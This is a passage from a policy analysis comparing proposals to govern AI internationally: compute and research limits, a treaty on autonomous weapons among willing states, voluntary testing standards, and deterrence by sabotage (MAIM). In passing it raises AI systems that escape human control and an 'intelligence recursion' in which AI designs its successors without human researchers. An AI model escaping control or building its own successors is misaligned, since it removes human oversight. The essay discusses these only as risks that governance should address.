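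The limit on chips helps enforce the upper threshold more than the lower one. If each of 16 hidden chips did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a generous estimate, together they would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴. To get there sooner, a state would have to hide many more chips, which intelligence agencies would be more likely to find.

The ban on research is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think the limits on computing would fail without it. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed threefold each year, then in five years a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous, and monitoring them would be impractical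 and unacceptable.

The paper's main text does not exempt armed forces. It describes an agreement meant to assure the United States and China that neither country "nor anyone else" is advancing AI capabilities, and it lists secret state-backed projects among the main threats to the plan. A defence ministry's data centre would presumably need monitoring like any other. At first, inspectors would need ongoing physical access to the chips, which armies would strongly resist. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information.

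The agreement would still leave most military AI unaffected, because a drone's recognition program would probably fall below the lower threshold and an army could keep using existing models to choose targets. It would therefore close the exemption for systems that might escape human control but do almost nothing about unlawful killing or escalation.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China alone would probably last a couple of years. They want every country to join eventually, but would give control to an Executive Council that begins with those two as its only members. Other states that joined would get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refused could face export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their AI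 projects.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither leading power wants this. They argue that leaders would change their minds if they understood the risk, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them, and that governments could begin with less demanding steps such as transparency measures. Their argument depends on leaders accepting a risk estimate on which experts disagree. A government that puts the risk at 0.1%, or thinks its rival will cheat, has much less reason to give up a lead in AI.

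Delay also weakens the plan. If someone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, limiting new training runs would no longer be enough, and governments would have to control how people use existing models. Negotiators would then have to return to application-level restrictions, which are the hardest to verify.

### A treaty without the objectors

The Geneva conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the outcome an "empty agreement".

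A willing government could host its own conference, as Canada did for landmines, or states could go to the UN General Assembly, where a majority decides. States used the Assembly for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty in talks that required consensus. Within a week, supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

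A treaty like this would bind its members' armed forces even where their civil AI laws exempt military uses. It could also be strict, because negotiators would not have to weaken the text to satisfy Russia or the United States.

But those two would probably stay outside, and so would other states that use partly autonomous weapons in their wars. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, although 122 states voted for it. Supporters can answer that treaties sometimes influence states that don't join, as the landmine ban may have influenced the United States. Members could also refuse to supply parts for banned weapons or to take part in operations that use them. This would matter more to a power that fights alongside allies than to one that fights alone, and cheap drone parts are available from many countries.

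Another option is a weaker arrangement that more states would accept. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a voluntary consortium in which governments write technical standards for testing AI weapons and keep updating them, much as engineers maintain internet protocols. Each government would have its own staff test its weapons and wouldn't have to reveal sensitive details. Such standards could keep up with the technology better than a treaty, but they could also fail unnoticed, because a government that tests in secret can report whatever it likes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that the consortium could also verify compliance, but then members would have to let outsiders see more. The list of governments that endorse the REAIM declarations is shrinking, which suggests that even voluntary standards may not attract everyone.

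This hypothetical example compares strong rules for a few states with weak rules for many. Suppose the harm from autonomous weapons is proportional to how much armies use them, a strict treaty cuts the harm its members cause by 90%, and a loose code cuts the harm its signatories cause by 10%.

| Agreement | Members' share of all use | Cut in members' harm | Cut in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose code, nearly everyone joins | 90% | 10% | 9% |
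| Strict treaty, only light users join | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Strict treaty, one heavy user also joins | 25% | 90% | 22.5% |

The strict treaty does better once its members account for more than a tenth of all use. Adding a single heavy user may therefore help it more than adding fifty countries that own no such weapons. Neither agreement would be enough against a system that could escape human control.

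States that join a strict treaty could still help write testing standards with those that don't, and the Geneva talks will continue for two years either way. The danger for the treaty's supporters is that hesitant governments use those talks as a reason to wait.

### Deterrence in place of agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a moratorium among states would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

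*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence. It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Rivals would start with spying and covert interference in training, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none should try for sole control.

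In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that sabotage is feasible. They say that frontier training needs data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. The clearest red line, in their view, is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They also want rivals to discuss their red lines, warn each other how they would escalate, and accept some inspection of data centres.

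Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. MIRI's own draft agreement, which Abecassis co-wrote, also describes such a process as taking "months or a few years".

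But slow progress doesn't prevent false alarms. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is running a dangerous project, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real one 80% of the time and wrongly report one 5% of the time when there was none. Only about a quarter of their warnings would be correct, so a government that bombed a data centre after each warning would usually be attacking a harmless project.

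Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states had a policy of deterrence. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Their proposal is indeed not the only source of danger, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects will be under more pressure to act on a doubtful warning. Their ladder of escalation reduces this problem if leaders respond to weak evidence with mild measures, and increases it if each side feels obliged to escalate.

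Other critics think the threat wouldn't deter anyone. An earlier critique by Iskander Rehman and two colleagues argued that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it may as well try. One of the three, a RAND researcher, later wrote or co-wrote *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which says that the threat "just isn't credible" because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

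A simple calculation shows the force of that last point. Let *V* be the value of success, *c* the cost of trying, *q* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *P* any further punishment that comes with it. Deterrence works when

*q* ≥ (*V* − *c*) / (*V* + *P*).

With *V* at 100, *c* at 5 and no further punishment, sabotage must have at least a 95% chance of success. If the punishment *P* is 100, a chance of about 48% is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja propose two further costs. Rivals would escalate against a state that ignored their warnings, and the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. But the punishments severe enough to make a large difference are also the most likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage could still be useful if it only slowed a project down or pushed it towards less risky methods.

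Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter rivals from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects. This doesn't depend on any AI law, so a military exemption offers no protection from it. Rivals would have as much reason to sabotage an army's project as a company's. But the threat applies only to attempts at superintelligence, and states would be unlikely to risk war over targeting software or drones. MAIM might also increase military use of AI, because governments would want better tools for breaking into data centres. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons wouldn't restrict those tools, because it excludes cyber capabilities.

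MAIM and MIRI's agreement have much in common in practice. Scher and colleagues would let members disrupt a project that breaks the rules, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will grow into a system of inspections. They disagree mostly about whether inspections or deterrence must come first. MIRI's plan requires trust that the two governments don't yet have. Deterrence might build that trust, but only after years of spying and sabotage that don't lead to war.

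The table compares how far each of the five proposals would address the claims that civil law doesn't stop dangerous military deployments and that effective restrictions need nearly every capable state to take part.

| Proposal | Civil law doesn't stop dangerous military deployments | Restrictions need nearly every capable state |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the exemption at home | Answers it directly, but only in countries that legislate and whose governments comply | Doesn't answer it |
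| Certify countries for civilian AI | Answers it partly, if the standards cover commercial models that armies buy | Could answer it for civilian AI if the largest markets join |
| Limit training for everyone | Answers it for future highly capable models, but leaves most present military uses alone | Would answer it if the United States and China agreed and enforced the limits on others |
| Treaty among willing states | Answers it for members' autonomous weapons | Mostly doesn't, because the heaviest users would probably stay out |
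| Deterrence by sabotage | Applies to military projects too, but only to attempts at superintelligence | Avoids the need for a treaty, but depends on detection and risks war |
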